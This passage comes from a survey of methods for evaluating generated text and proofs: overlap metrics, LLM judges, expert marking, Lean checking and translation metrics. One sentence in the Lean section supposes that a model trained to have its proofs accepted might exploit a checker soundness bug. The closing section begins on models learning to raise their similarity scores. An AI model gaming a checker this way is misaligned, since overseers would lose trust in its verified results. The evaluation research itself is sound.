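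The metrics did not even measure similarity well on another kind of feedback, instructors' comments on university essays. In *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026), two people rated how similar 120 pairs of comments were in what they addressed and what they said about it. BLEU's correlation with the average rating was below 0.1, and the correlations for BERTScore and MPNet, which DiVERT's evaluation also used, were below 0.3. The best embedding model reached 0.67, and a Gemini model that followed the raters' guidelines reached 0.81.

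The method also fixes the repetition problem by letting each generated comment match only one reference comment. With ROUGE-L, three copies of the explanation of 77 would lower precision from 1 to 0.55.

### Fixed lists of misconceptions

Many later studies avoid comparing free text by asking a system to find the right entry in a list. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) had models describe the misconception behind a wrong answer, then ranked Eedi's 2,587 listed misconceptions by their cosine similarity to the description. The score is 1 if the correct entry comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/25, with 0 for anything lower. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.271. Different results can produce the same average. For example, 0.25 could mean that the correct entry always came fourth, or that it came first in a quarter of cases and below 25th in the rest.

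Ranking reduces the effect of style. If a model's wordy description lowers its similarity to every entry by about the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But the encoder can still confuse entries that differ by one important word, so some systems have a language model choose the entry. In *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy was 72% on one benchmark and 68% on another.

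A list can also contain several suitable entries. Mitton and colleagues scored only the tutor's label as correct, so "Multiplies base by exponent" would lose marks in the example above despite describing the same error. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) found that 93.8% of 2,258 narrow topics in Eedi's data were linked to at least two misconceptions. This makes a single correct label harder to defend, although it doesn't show that several misconceptions lead to the same wrong answer.

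Most misconceptions are also rare. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) counted 1,604 misconceptions among 4,370 labelled wrong answers, and only 23 occurred at least 15 times. Researchers can test recognition of those 23 fairly well, but they have little evidence about each of the others.

### Judges, simulated students and real students

Fernandez and colleagues hoped for metrics based on language models that could judge whether two explanations were equivalent. Members of the same group tried this in *LookAlike* (Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025), which repeated that ROUGE and BERTScore were unsuitable and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a generated explanation was mathematically equivalent to the teacher's. The system was given the wrong answer and only had to explain it, which leaves fewer acceptable explanations. GPT-4o-mini judged 57.2% of the new system's explanations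 equivalent, compared with 47.7% of DiVERT's.

Two people with teaching experience also judged whether 120 explanations fitted the students' wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with one (kappa) was between 0.51 and 0.56, and with the other between 0.31 and 0.41. Requiring an explanation to mean the same as the reference also keeps part of the original problem, since a strict judge would reject "Counts backwards instead of forwards" for differing in meaning from the teacher's explanation.

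Agreement among several LLM judges is not enough to validate them. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three models classify students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60. The models diagnosed conceptual gaps too readily. Two human raters had reached only 0.59 before discussing their disagreements, so the task was hard for people too.

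The choice of scoring rule can affect results more than the choice of system. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) had language models tutor simulated students and then gave the students a new problem. Exact matching counted 42.1% of the tutoring sessions as successful, while an LLM judge that accepted paraphrases and evidence of understanding counted 81.3% of the same sessions. The judge agreed well with human annotators, but because the students were simulated, neither figure shows whether real students would learn.

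Experts can also judge an explanation without a reference. For *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), specialists in immunology and physiology rated whether a generated misconception was reasonable, without requiring it to be the only possible one. This gives credit to valid alternatives, but the specialists were also co-authors, which could have made them lenient.

Another check is whether a misconception leads to the wrong answer it is supposed to explain. Ross and Andreas use this to filter training data. A simulated student who believes the range is "the largest number in the list" should answer 17 when asked for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The same check would catch the change from "product" to "sum", because adding 12 and 15 doesn't give 180. However, a good explanation can fail the check because the simulated student makes a different mistake. Given a misconception, GPT-4.1 chose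 the corresponding wrong answer only 66.3% of the time, although it solved 92.4% of the questions correctly.

Data from real students can show whether an error is common, which was the teachers' main doubt about the explanations in the DiVERT study. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that the most popular wrong answer among simulated students matched the one among real students on only about 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tests whether models can predict the exact answer a student will choose. Many of its questions have only two options, so guessing succeeds 41.3% of the time, and a model's accuracy has to be compared with that figure.

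The popularity of a wrong answer isn't enough to identify its cause. A student may answer 14 for 7² because they think squaring a number means doubling it, or because they read the question carelessly.

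## How generated proofs are judged

As with explanations of students' errors, valid proofs can differ widely, and a near-copy of a valid proof can be wrong.

For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n. Suppose that the first proof below is the reference.

- Reference: "Factor the expression as n(n + 1). One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so their product is even."
- Proof by cases: "If n is even, both terms are even, and so is their sum. If n is odd, both terms are odd, and two odd numbers add up to an even one."
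- Near-copy: "Factor the expression as n(n + 1). One of two consecutive whole numbers is always odd, so their product is even."

ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.42 for the proof by cases, which is valid, and 0.95 for the near-copy, which is not. The near-copy's error is also easy to miss, because each of its statements is true. Two consecutive whole numbers do include an odd one, and their product is even. The error is in the word "so", because an odd factor doesn't make a product even (3 × 5 is 15). Checking each statement separately would not catch this.

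### Step-by-step marking in NaturalProver

Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NaturalProver*, trained GPT-3 on about 12,500 theorems and proofs from ProofWiki, an online collection that volunteers write. Fifteen mathematics students at the University of Washington then judged the proofs it wrote for new theorems. Each student first read the theorem and its human-written proof, and could skip any they didn't understand. The generated proof then appeared one step at a time. For each step, the student recorded whether it was correct, whether it would help someone prove the theorem, and which errors it contained. The main kinds of error were these:

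| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misapplied definition | "x is even, so x = 2k + 1 for some whole number k" |
| Invented theorem | Citing a result that does not exist |
| Circular argument | Citing Pythagoras's theorem in its own proof |
| False equation | "x + x = 3x for every real number x" |
| Invalid derivation | "2r + 1 = 2(r + 1)" |
| Skipped step | "x is not a multiple of 3, so x³ leaves remainder 1 or 8 on division by 9" |
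| Repetition | Restating a condition of the theorem as if it were progress |

After the last step, the student marked the whole proof from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. The best version of the system got 32% of its proofs right overall, with 48% on proofs of up to four steps and 16% on longer ones. Models have improved so much since then that these percentages are only of historical interest, but the study also compared the students' marks with overlap metrics.

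One of the metrics was GLEU, which counts shared n-grams sentence by sentence. Across four versions of the system, its correlation with the share of correct proofs was 0.93. Welleck and colleagues concluded that optimising for such metrics might be a workable strategy, though it would offer no guarantees about particular kinds of reasoning. But with only four data points, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to almost 1. The researchers also calculated it on the theorems they used during development. The results on the 100 test theorems are less favourable to GLEU.

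| What the model received besides the theorem | GLEU | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4 | 13% |
| Titles of 20 possibly relevant theorems and definitions | 26.6 | 24% |
| Titles of those that the human proof cites | 35.3 | 24% |
| The same titles, with a search that favours using them | 34.5 | 32% |

These figures give a correlation of 0.76. Telling the model which theorems the human proof cites raised GLEU by almost nine points but left the share of correct proofs unchanged. The search then raised that share while GLEU fell slightly. With only about 100 proofs per version, the gain from the search could be partly luck. Still, much of the rise in GLEU evidently came from using the same theorems as the human proof, whether or not the model combined them correctly.

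The reference proof can also be wrong. One of the theorems states that an even whole number plus 5 is odd. ProofWiki's proof of it contained an error, while NaturalProver wrote a correct and substantially different proof. A similarity score would have favoured a copy of the faulty proof over the correct one.

### Marks from experts

More recent studies use experts and give partial credit. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level and had five models write proofs for them. The 48 markers all had at least some PhD-level training and marked only problems in their own fields. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours on the work.

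The markers used six levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure received 0.25, while one with only a fault in its presentation received 0.9, the lowest passing mark. Two experts marked each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The markers were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if its approach differed from the reference.

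*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 generated solutions to 145 competition problems. Five experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a university competition, marked the solutions from 0 to 7. A language model drafted a marking scheme for each problem from its reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of these schemes to be reasonable. One scheme gave one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps. The experts used the schemes as a guide to the expected solution and gave credit for valid alternatives.

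For 41% of the solutions, more than one expert gave a mark, and these marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This agreement is good but less impressive than it sounds, because many solutions earned very low marks, and two experts who are both choosing between 0 and 1 will always be within a point of each other.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also graded proofs from 0 to 7 on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They based their main results on human marks because they did not consider automatic graders a full substitute. However, they trusted a language model to check short final answers, where it agreed with people on 791 of 800.

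One example shows why a correct answer isn't enough. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model o3 assumed that g was a straight line, found g(x) = 5x and gave it as the only solution. The answer is correct, but the proof doesn't rule out functions that aren't straight lines, so it would earn little or no credit in a competition.

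### Where automatic graders differ from experts

The experts in QEDBench passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven language models marked the same proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, with 72.2%. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed, and failed 12.3% of those they passed. These errors partly cancelled out, so its pass rate looked far more accurate than its individual decisions. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of all proofs, including 74.8% of those the experts failed.

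GPT-5.2 Pro was the closest to the experts in most fields, and its marks had a correlation of 0.69 with theirs, but it passed 38.0% of the proofs they had failed. A stricter marking scheme, which penalised advanced theorems used without proof, left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.67.

Several graders were too generous in combinatorics, where proofs often have to construct an object with particular properties. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's marks there were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, some graders were harsher than the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that specialists accept abbreviated routine steps for which these graders deducted marks.

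Averages can hide such errors. Luong and colleagues built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and used it to mark the work of 14 models. Its average mark for each model correlated with the human average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. On a wider set of 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. When models had to sort individual solutions into four categories, from "incorrect" to "correct", the best accuracy was 54%, compared with about 25% for guessing. This second test was also harder because the graders saw no reference solution or marking guidelines, so averaging explains only part of the difference.

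The Gemini grader made both lenient and harsh mistakes. In one inequality problem, a model's solution relied on the false inference that A ≥ B and A ≥ C imply B ≥ C. For example, 5 is at least 1 and at least 3, but 1 is not at least 3. The human marker gave the solution 0, but the grader accepted the step. In a geometry problem, a model's proof differed from the reference, and one of its lemmas (intermediate results) left out a necessary condition. With the condition restored, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the argument worked. The human marker gave the proof 6 out of 7, but the grader gave it 0.

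Automatic graders can also give a proof too many marks because it resembles a good one. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 solutions on which their grader's score had differed from the experts' by at least two points in some runs. When the grader scored too high, it had often rewarded a solution for following the structure of the marking scheme or using sophisticated methods, even though a central claim was false. An LLM judge can therefore overrate a proof for matching the expected outline, much as ROUGE can overrate a text for matching the reference's words.

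### Consulting a reference instead of measuring distance from it

A similarity metric lowers a proof's score for every departure from the reference proof. A marker can still use the reference to learn what makes the problem difficult, then decide whether the candidate proof deals with that difficulty in its own way. Accordingly, the instructions for Luong and colleagues' grader describe the reference as "one valid approach".

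Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, designed a grader that consults several references. They collected many human solutions to each problem from an online forum. Their grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, works in five steps:

1. It groups the human solutions by approach.
2. It finds the group most similar to the candidate.
3. It identifies the main ideas in that group's solution.
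4. It divides seven marks among them.
5. It looks for errors in the candidate and assigns the marks.

Similarity is still used, but only to choose which solution the grader consults. A proof by cases would be matched with other proofs by cases, so the grader would not require it to factor n² + n.

RefGrader and the study by Ma and colleagues both tested what each kind of help contributes. The table gives the average difference between automatic and human marks, in points out of 7. The ProofBench results are for o3. The other columns are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on solutions from MathArena, a public evaluation of models on competition problems, and on solutions to 90 problems shortlisted for the IMO.

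| What the grader uses | ProofBench | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and candidate only | 1.68 | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Plus reference solution | 1.33 | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Plus reference solution and marking scheme | 0.96 | 1.49 | 1.26 |

Mahdavi and colleagues found that a grader with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme could recognise complete proofs but was too generous to partial ones. On MathArena, only 32% of its marks were within a point of the human mark, while giving every solution the most common mark would have achieved 56%. With a reference and a marking scheme, the figure rose to 63%, and a version that gave more marks for ideas that are harder to find reached 67%. A reference shows one way to finish the proof, but not how many marks an unfinished proof should get. The reference alone helped a little on MathArena and more on the other two sets, but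 adding a marking scheme gave the larger improvement on all three.

The ProofBench results probably overstate the benefit of a marking scheme. The automatic grader used the same schemes as the human experts, and it did worse when Ma and colleagues replaced those schemes with newly generated ones. Part of its agreement with the experts therefore came from using the same criteria.

A grader that applies a marking scheme too literally can also penalise valid proofs for differing from it. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to penalise any departure from the scheme, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 points, and its marks became too low on average. The same instruction reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error from 1.34 to 1.23 points, because its marks had been too high before.

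Ma and colleagues' final grader takes the median mark from five runs of o3, each given a reference and a marking scheme. In 77.7% of cases, its mark was within one point of the experts' mark. Ma and colleagues also used the grader to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 out of 7 in the experts' marks, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect". Choosing the best proof every time would have given an average of 4.62. Partial marks help here because they can rank proofs that would all be labelled "correct".

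GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, came closer to human decisions. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) used it to mark thousands of olympiad proofs. The model was given a reference solution, but its instructions allowed proofs that took a different approach. It could give only 7, 6, 5 or 0, and a problem counted as solved if its proof received 5 or more.

A panel of IMO medallists then marked 50 of the proofs without seeing the automatic marks. In 48 cases, the panel and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on whether the proof solved the problem. Their exact marks matched in 30 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's mark was lower in the other 20. GPT-5.6 Sol passed none of the 12 proofs that the panel failed, whereas even the most accurate judges in QEDBench passed more than a third of such proofs. QEDBench used different problems and marking rules, so the gap may not be due only to a better model.

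The 96% agreement also depends on how Hasan and colleagues chose the sample, which included 14 proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol had marked 0 and 12 with each of the other marks. Both disagreements were among the 14 zeros, so about one in seven of those rejections was wrong. At that rate, if GPT-5.6 Sol rejected half of a system's proofs, about 7% of its decisions would be wrong, although 14 proofs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

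Hasan and colleagues also recorded, separately from the mark, whether each proof contained three key steps from the reference. One problem is to determine whether an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers can exist in which, from some point on, each term is the product of all earlier terms divided by their sum. The reference proves that no such sequence can exist, because the prime factors of the running total would eventually stop changing, which is impossible when every new term makes the total larger.

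GPT-5.5 reached the same contradiction after receiving a short sketch of the strategy. It limited the possible prime factors with an argument about remainders instead of using the reference's first key step, which divides the total and the next term by their greatest common divisor. The proof earned 7 out of 7 even though it lacked one of the three reference steps. A score based on the share of reference steps present would have been two thirds.

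### Checking proofs in a formal language

Research-level proofs are harder to mark, partly because they can fail by leaving something out. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes generated proofs that are "locally convincing yet globally incomplete". Each passage looks sound, but a lemma remains unproved or a cited theorem doesn't support the claim. To find such a gap, a marker has to keep track of everything that still needs to be justified. Human experts judged the paper's system on two sets of ten research problems and passed eight proofs in each. In a larger test on 300 problems, the proof checker Lean verified 213 proofs.

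Once a theorem and its proof are written in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms or results already proved. The theorem about n² + n might become:

∀ n : ℕ, Even (n ^ 2 + n)

The kernel checks each proof on its own, without comparing it to another proof, so it would accept a formal version of either the factoring proof or the proof by cases. It would reject a faithful formal version of the near-copy, which needs a proof that any product with an odd factor is even, because no such proof exists. An author also can't leave out a lemma, because the steps that depend on it would fail.

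According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), checking proofs by computer reduces the need for mathematicians to check the same work repeatedly by hand. Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, has a large library of proved results that new proofs can use.

Lean can check a proof whichever argument it follows, so it doesn't need a reference proof for comparison. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard was still formalising a modern proof of it in Lean when, in September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalised a complete proof. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, the model had followed a different argument, based on a 1995 account of the original proof.

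Lean would also accept a proof of a weaker claim, such as that n² + n is even for every even n. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, either by reading it or with the equivalence checks described earlier. Lean also lets authors add their own axioms, so readers need to know which axioms a proof uses.

The papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show why these checks matter. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of those three included Lean code. But the post warns that readers need to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had done so systematically for this release.

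In particular, the code may concern a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, 290 theorems have Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but counting every paper with working code as formally verified would still give too high a total.

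The checker can also be faulty. Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. This is a much smaller risk than an unsuitable formal statement, because a bug in the kernel affects only proofs that happen to trigger it. But a model trained to get its proofs accepted might find and exploit such a bug.

The effort required used to be a strong argument against formal checking. Ma and colleagues worked with ordinary mathematical prose in 2025 partly because automatic translation into Lean was still unreliable. By November 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. For finished research proofs, the main human task is increasingly to check that the formal statement is the right one.

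Lean gives no partial credit, so students and competition entrants often need another way to have their proofs judged. It rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense. The geometry proof that earned 6 out of 7 from a human marker would fail in Lean until someone added the missing condition to its lemma.

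## When similarity scores do agree with people

Similarity scores do badly on stories, proofs and explanations of students' errors, but they can match people's preferences fairly well on everyday requests to chatbots. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They had other language models write reference answers, used BLEU to score both models' answers against these references, and counted how often the user's choice had the higher score.

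| Scoring method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
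| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences to score answers without a reference. The paper gives 77.6% for the larger reward model in its results section but 75.6% in its introduction. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points. BLEU scored 2.5 points below the smaller reward model, a gap that could be due to chance. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain BLEU's nine-point lead over answer length.

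ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. Combining BLEU with a reward model worked better than using either alone, so each apparently detects something the other misses.

In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred answer labelled the two languages and gave 6.1 billion, as the reference did, and scored 0.18 on BLEU. The other answer gave 6.955 billion and scored 0.10. BLEU can give a higher score to an answer with a correct fact if the reference contains that fact and the other answer does not.

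These results look much better than the correlations for Twitter replies and stories, partly because the texts were compared differently. Those correlations pooled texts written for different prompts, whereas Chang and colleagues compared only pairs of answers to the same request, so an oddly worded reference affects both answers' scores.

### Limits of the chatbot result

Chang and colleagues removed every pair the user called a tie, which took out the closest decisions. They also removed pairs in which the request or either answer had fewer than 10 words or more than 512 tokens, so the result doesn't cover one-line answers or long reports.

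The remaining chatbots may have differed widely in quality. If many pairs contained one competent answer and one confused one, a crude score could often pick the better one. The same score might do much worse on two good answers from current models, which is the comparison developers usually need.

Length also explains part of the agreement. Always choosing the longer answer beats guessing by 15 points, and BLEU beats it by 24. BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score of any answer shorter than the reference, and Claude's references were about 1.6 times as long as the answers. If the reference has 320 tokens and two answers have 200 and 150, the penalty multiplies their scores by 0.55 and 0.32, so the longer answer scores 70% higher even when the same share of its n-grams match.

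Length alone doesn't explain the agreement, because neither the penalty nor n-gram precision reached high agreement on its own. Testing pairs of similar length would show how much agreement remains.

Users may also not have checked the facts, so a long, confident answer containing a false statement could get both their vote and the higher BLEU score.

Chang and colleagues then sorted 18,219 pairs by subject, using one Claude reference for each. BLEU agreed most with the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They suggest this was because equivalent expressions can be written in different notation, which overlap metrics treat as a mismatch.

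The good result on writing is harder to explain, since people can fulfil a writing request in many ways. The category included summarising, editing and role-play, and some bad answers may have used different words from good ones, for example because they ignored the requested format or subject. So BLEU can work on an open-ended task if bad answers look very different from any good one.

### Translation

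Similarity scores should suit translation, because the source text determines most of the content. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings for about 20 systems in each language pair. WMT is an annual conference that runs translation competitions. The table averages results over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations.

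| Method | Uses the reference | System pairs in the same order as people's | Accuracy on single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | No | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| TASER-Ref (the reasoning model o3 as a judge) | Yes | 84.6% | 54.9% |
| TASER-No-Ref (the same without a reference) | No | 82.8% | 49.9% |
| chrF | Yes | 78.3% | 55.4% |
| BERTScore | Yes | 77.2% | 55.3% |
| BLEU | Yes | 76.7% | 54.3% |
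| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | 72.0% | 53.9% |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 70.1% | 53.9% |
| Control that reads only the translation | No | 57.3% | 49.4% |

MetricX and COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. Such metrics had beaten BLEU in recent years, and Lavie and colleagues call the reversal surprising. They point out that the 2025 competition used longer, deliberately difficult passages and covered more languages than before, but they don't claim that these changes fully explain the result.

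This is partly because some developers tune translation systems to raise COMET or similar scores, which makes those scores a poor guide to the quality of the tuned systems. Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with systems that had probably not been tuned this way. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 on a measure closely related to the share of system pairs ranked in the right order, which put it level with BLEU, still at 0.77. Kocmi and colleagues (2025) warned that the automatic scores in their preliminary ranking of the translation systems might favour systems that use metrics to choose among possible translations. They said that the human ranking would replace the preliminary one.

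BLEU still ranked almost a quarter of system pairs in the wrong order, and GPT-4.1 did clearly better. Every method was weak on single passages. The control, which used neither the source nor the reference, was only about six points behind chrF. LLM judges without a reference did particularly badly there, perhaps because they gave many translations the same score. Giving o3 the reference raised its accuracy by five points, so a reference can help even when the judge doesn't simply measure the distance from it.

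These figures also come from passages well suited to comparing systems, because people rated only the half that the systems had translated most differently. WMT (2026) scheduled another round of automated evaluation for its October 2026 conference.

Limited room for variation therefore helps a similarity score without making it reliable.

### Good references of similar length

A high similarity score doesn't indicate quality if the reference answer is poor. In the chatbot experiment, when BLEU used references from the weakest model, it was less accurate than choosing the longer answer.

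Human references can be poor too. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where judges ranked the reference above every system with three pairs where they ranked it around the middle. BLEU and BERTScore's agreement with people was about 0.15 lower where the references were poor. Several LLM judges that saw no reference did better there, by up to 0.20. The groups contain different languages, which may explain some of the change, but agreement fell more for overlap and embedding metrics than for any other method.

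Language models now often write better texts than the people who supplied the references, and a similarity score can only penalise the improvement. In *References Matter*, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents of various kinds without knowing who or what had written them. Claude 3.5's summaries averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.54 for the human-written references. When the students picked the best summary of each document, they chose Claude's 17% of the time, compared with an average of 9% for each human summary. On these texts, no similarity metric correlated more than weakly with the ratings of individual summaries.

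Some widely used references were never meant as summaries. One large news dataset uses the highlights that news websites print beside their articles. *References Matter* scored these highlights against ten summaries written by crowd workers, and the overlap metrics placed them below almost every system's output. Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the highlights are bad, but earlier critics found that they contain facts missing from the article and links to other stories, which a good summary would leave out.

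The length of a reference matters separately from its quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the chatbots' answers, and BLEU agreed with users less when it used those references than when it used Claude's. Across the reference models, the correlation between the difference in length from the answers and agreement with users was −0.78.

Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts add so many unmatched n-grams that they obscure the useful matches. The brevity penalty is another possible explanation. If the reference has 900 tokens, answers of 200 and 150 tokens have penalties of 0.030 and 0.007. This gives the longer answer more than a fourfold advantage before n-gram matches are considered, so BLEU does little more than compare lengths. That would explain why agreement with Gemini's references fell towards the 65.1% for length alone.

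### Several references

Agreement with users rose as Chang and colleagues added references, up to five. However, they started with Gemini's references and added Claude's fourth, so the references also became more suitable as their number grew. A single reference from Claude or GPT-4o already gave over 72% agreement, and five references from different models gave 74.2%. The gain over one good reference was about two points at most, which could be chance. BLEU also uses the reference closest in length to the answer, so extra references may help partly by supplying one of a similar length.

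Using more references makes scores depend less on how any one reference is worded. *References Matter* used 100 news articles, each with 11 human summaries, to compare 20 summarisation systems. It picked one human summary of each article at random as the reference, ranked the systems by each metric, and repeated this 100 times with new picks. The average Kendall correlation between two such rankings was 0.38 for BLEU, 0.51 for ROUGE-1 and 0.79 for BERTScore. If there were no ties, switching between two equally valid sets of references would therefore reverse the order of about 31% of system pairs under BLEU, 24% under ROUGE-1 and 10% under BERTScore. BLEU's lowest correlation was −0.27, which means one ranking partly reversed the other.

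When ROUGE used only the score from the best-matching reference for each summary, it needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging ROUGE-L over all the references gave steadier rankings than BERTScore when there were more than three references.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, ranking systems by output length would give the same order with any set of references. On the 100 news articles, adding references improved the correlation with human ratings for summaries from older systems. For the language-model summaries that students often rated above the human-written ones, adding references had no effect or slightly lowered the correlation. With more references, a valid alternative is more likely to match one of them, but a candidate that is better than all of them doesn't benefit.

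### Large gaps and many items

*References Matter* also ranked the same four language models on three collections of summaries. The table shows how far apart the models' ROUGE-1 scores were and the average Kendall correlation between rankings that each used a different single reference.

| Collection | Documents | Highest minus lowest ROUGE-1 | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUC2004 | 489 | 10.3 | 0.99 |
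| GUMSum | 48 | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| SummEval | 100 | 1.6 | 0.58 |

The ranking hardly ever changed on DUC2004, although its human summaries were no more alike than those in the other collections. *References Matter* suggests that the strict 75-character limit kept the ranking stable. The wide gaps between the scores and the larger number of documents may explain it just as well. Nobody rated these models' DUC2004 summaries, so it is unknown whether the stable ranking was correct.

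For translation, Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a gap in BLEU scores has to be before people notice a difference. When two systems differed by 3.0 points, there was an 80% chance that human ratings would also show a statistically significant difference. A gap of 0.87 points was enough for an 80% chance that the BLEU difference itself was significant. A two-point gap will therefore usually recur on new text, but it is weak evidence that people would rate one system higher. Researchers have often treated a gap of 0.5 points as meaningful.

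Averaging over many items reduces random error. Suppose system A writes better answers than system B, and this raises its average score by 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores vary independently, A will have the higher average score in about 67% of tests with 10 prompts, 92% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

Now suppose A also writes longer answers, and the metric lowers its scores by 0.3 standard deviations because of their length. B is then ahead by 0.1 on average. B will win 76% of tests with 100 prompts and 99% of tests with 1,000, so a larger test makes the wrong conclusion more likely. Length had this kind of systematic effect on BERTScore precision in RECOM, and averaging over more than 11,000 questions did not remove it.

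Similarity scores agree with people more reliably when two systems differ widely in quality, not just in score, but a developer who already knows that one system is much better hardly needs a metric. The scores are more useful for detecting serious failures, such as a software update that makes a translation system drop half of each sentence.

### When metrics without references did better

Before LLM judges became common, researchers built metrics that needed no reference. *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three of them with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and MoverScore on eight collections of human ratings. GPTScore and BARTScore used the probability that the language models GPT-2 and BART, respectively, assigned to a text. UniEval used a trained model's answers to yes-or-no questions about the text.

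UniEval, BARTScore and GPTScore usually agreed better with people than similarity scores did. For the coherence of news summaries in SummEval, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for UniEval and 0.33 for BERTScore, the best of the reference-based metrics. On another collection of news summaries, the correlation was 0.62 for BARTScore and 0.22 for BERTScore. Sheng and colleagues shuffled the sentences of good summaries. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR mostly gave the shuffled version the same score as the original, while GPTScore and BARTScore gave it a lower score far more often.

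Dialogue was the main exception. On conversations in which speakers had assigned personalities, the correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.26 for BERTScore, 0.22 for UniEval and close to zero for the other two metrics without references. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the underlying models could not represent the wide range of possible replies. A reference supplied one sensible reply, so a weak similarity metric can do better on an open task than a metric whose model handles the task even less well. These models are much older than current LLM judges, so the result shouldn't be applied to them.

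Agreement with people also tended to weaken for both BERTScore and the reference-free metrics as the summarisation systems improved. These metrics were better at identifying bad summaries than at ranking good ones.

Before using a metric on a new task, Sheng and colleagues recommend collecting human ratings for 50 randomly chosen texts and checking how well the metric's scores correlate with them. They regard a correlation above 0.3 as moderate agreement. This check is better than none, but the threshold is generous, because with 50 texts a measured correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.53.

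### Training a model to raise its similarity score

A score that ranks existing answers well may stop doing so when developers train a model to raise it, because the model can learn whatever produces a high score. Chang and colleagues tested this with BLEU. For each request, the model wrote eight answers, and the training method, called GRPO, converted each answer's reward into an advantage:

Advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

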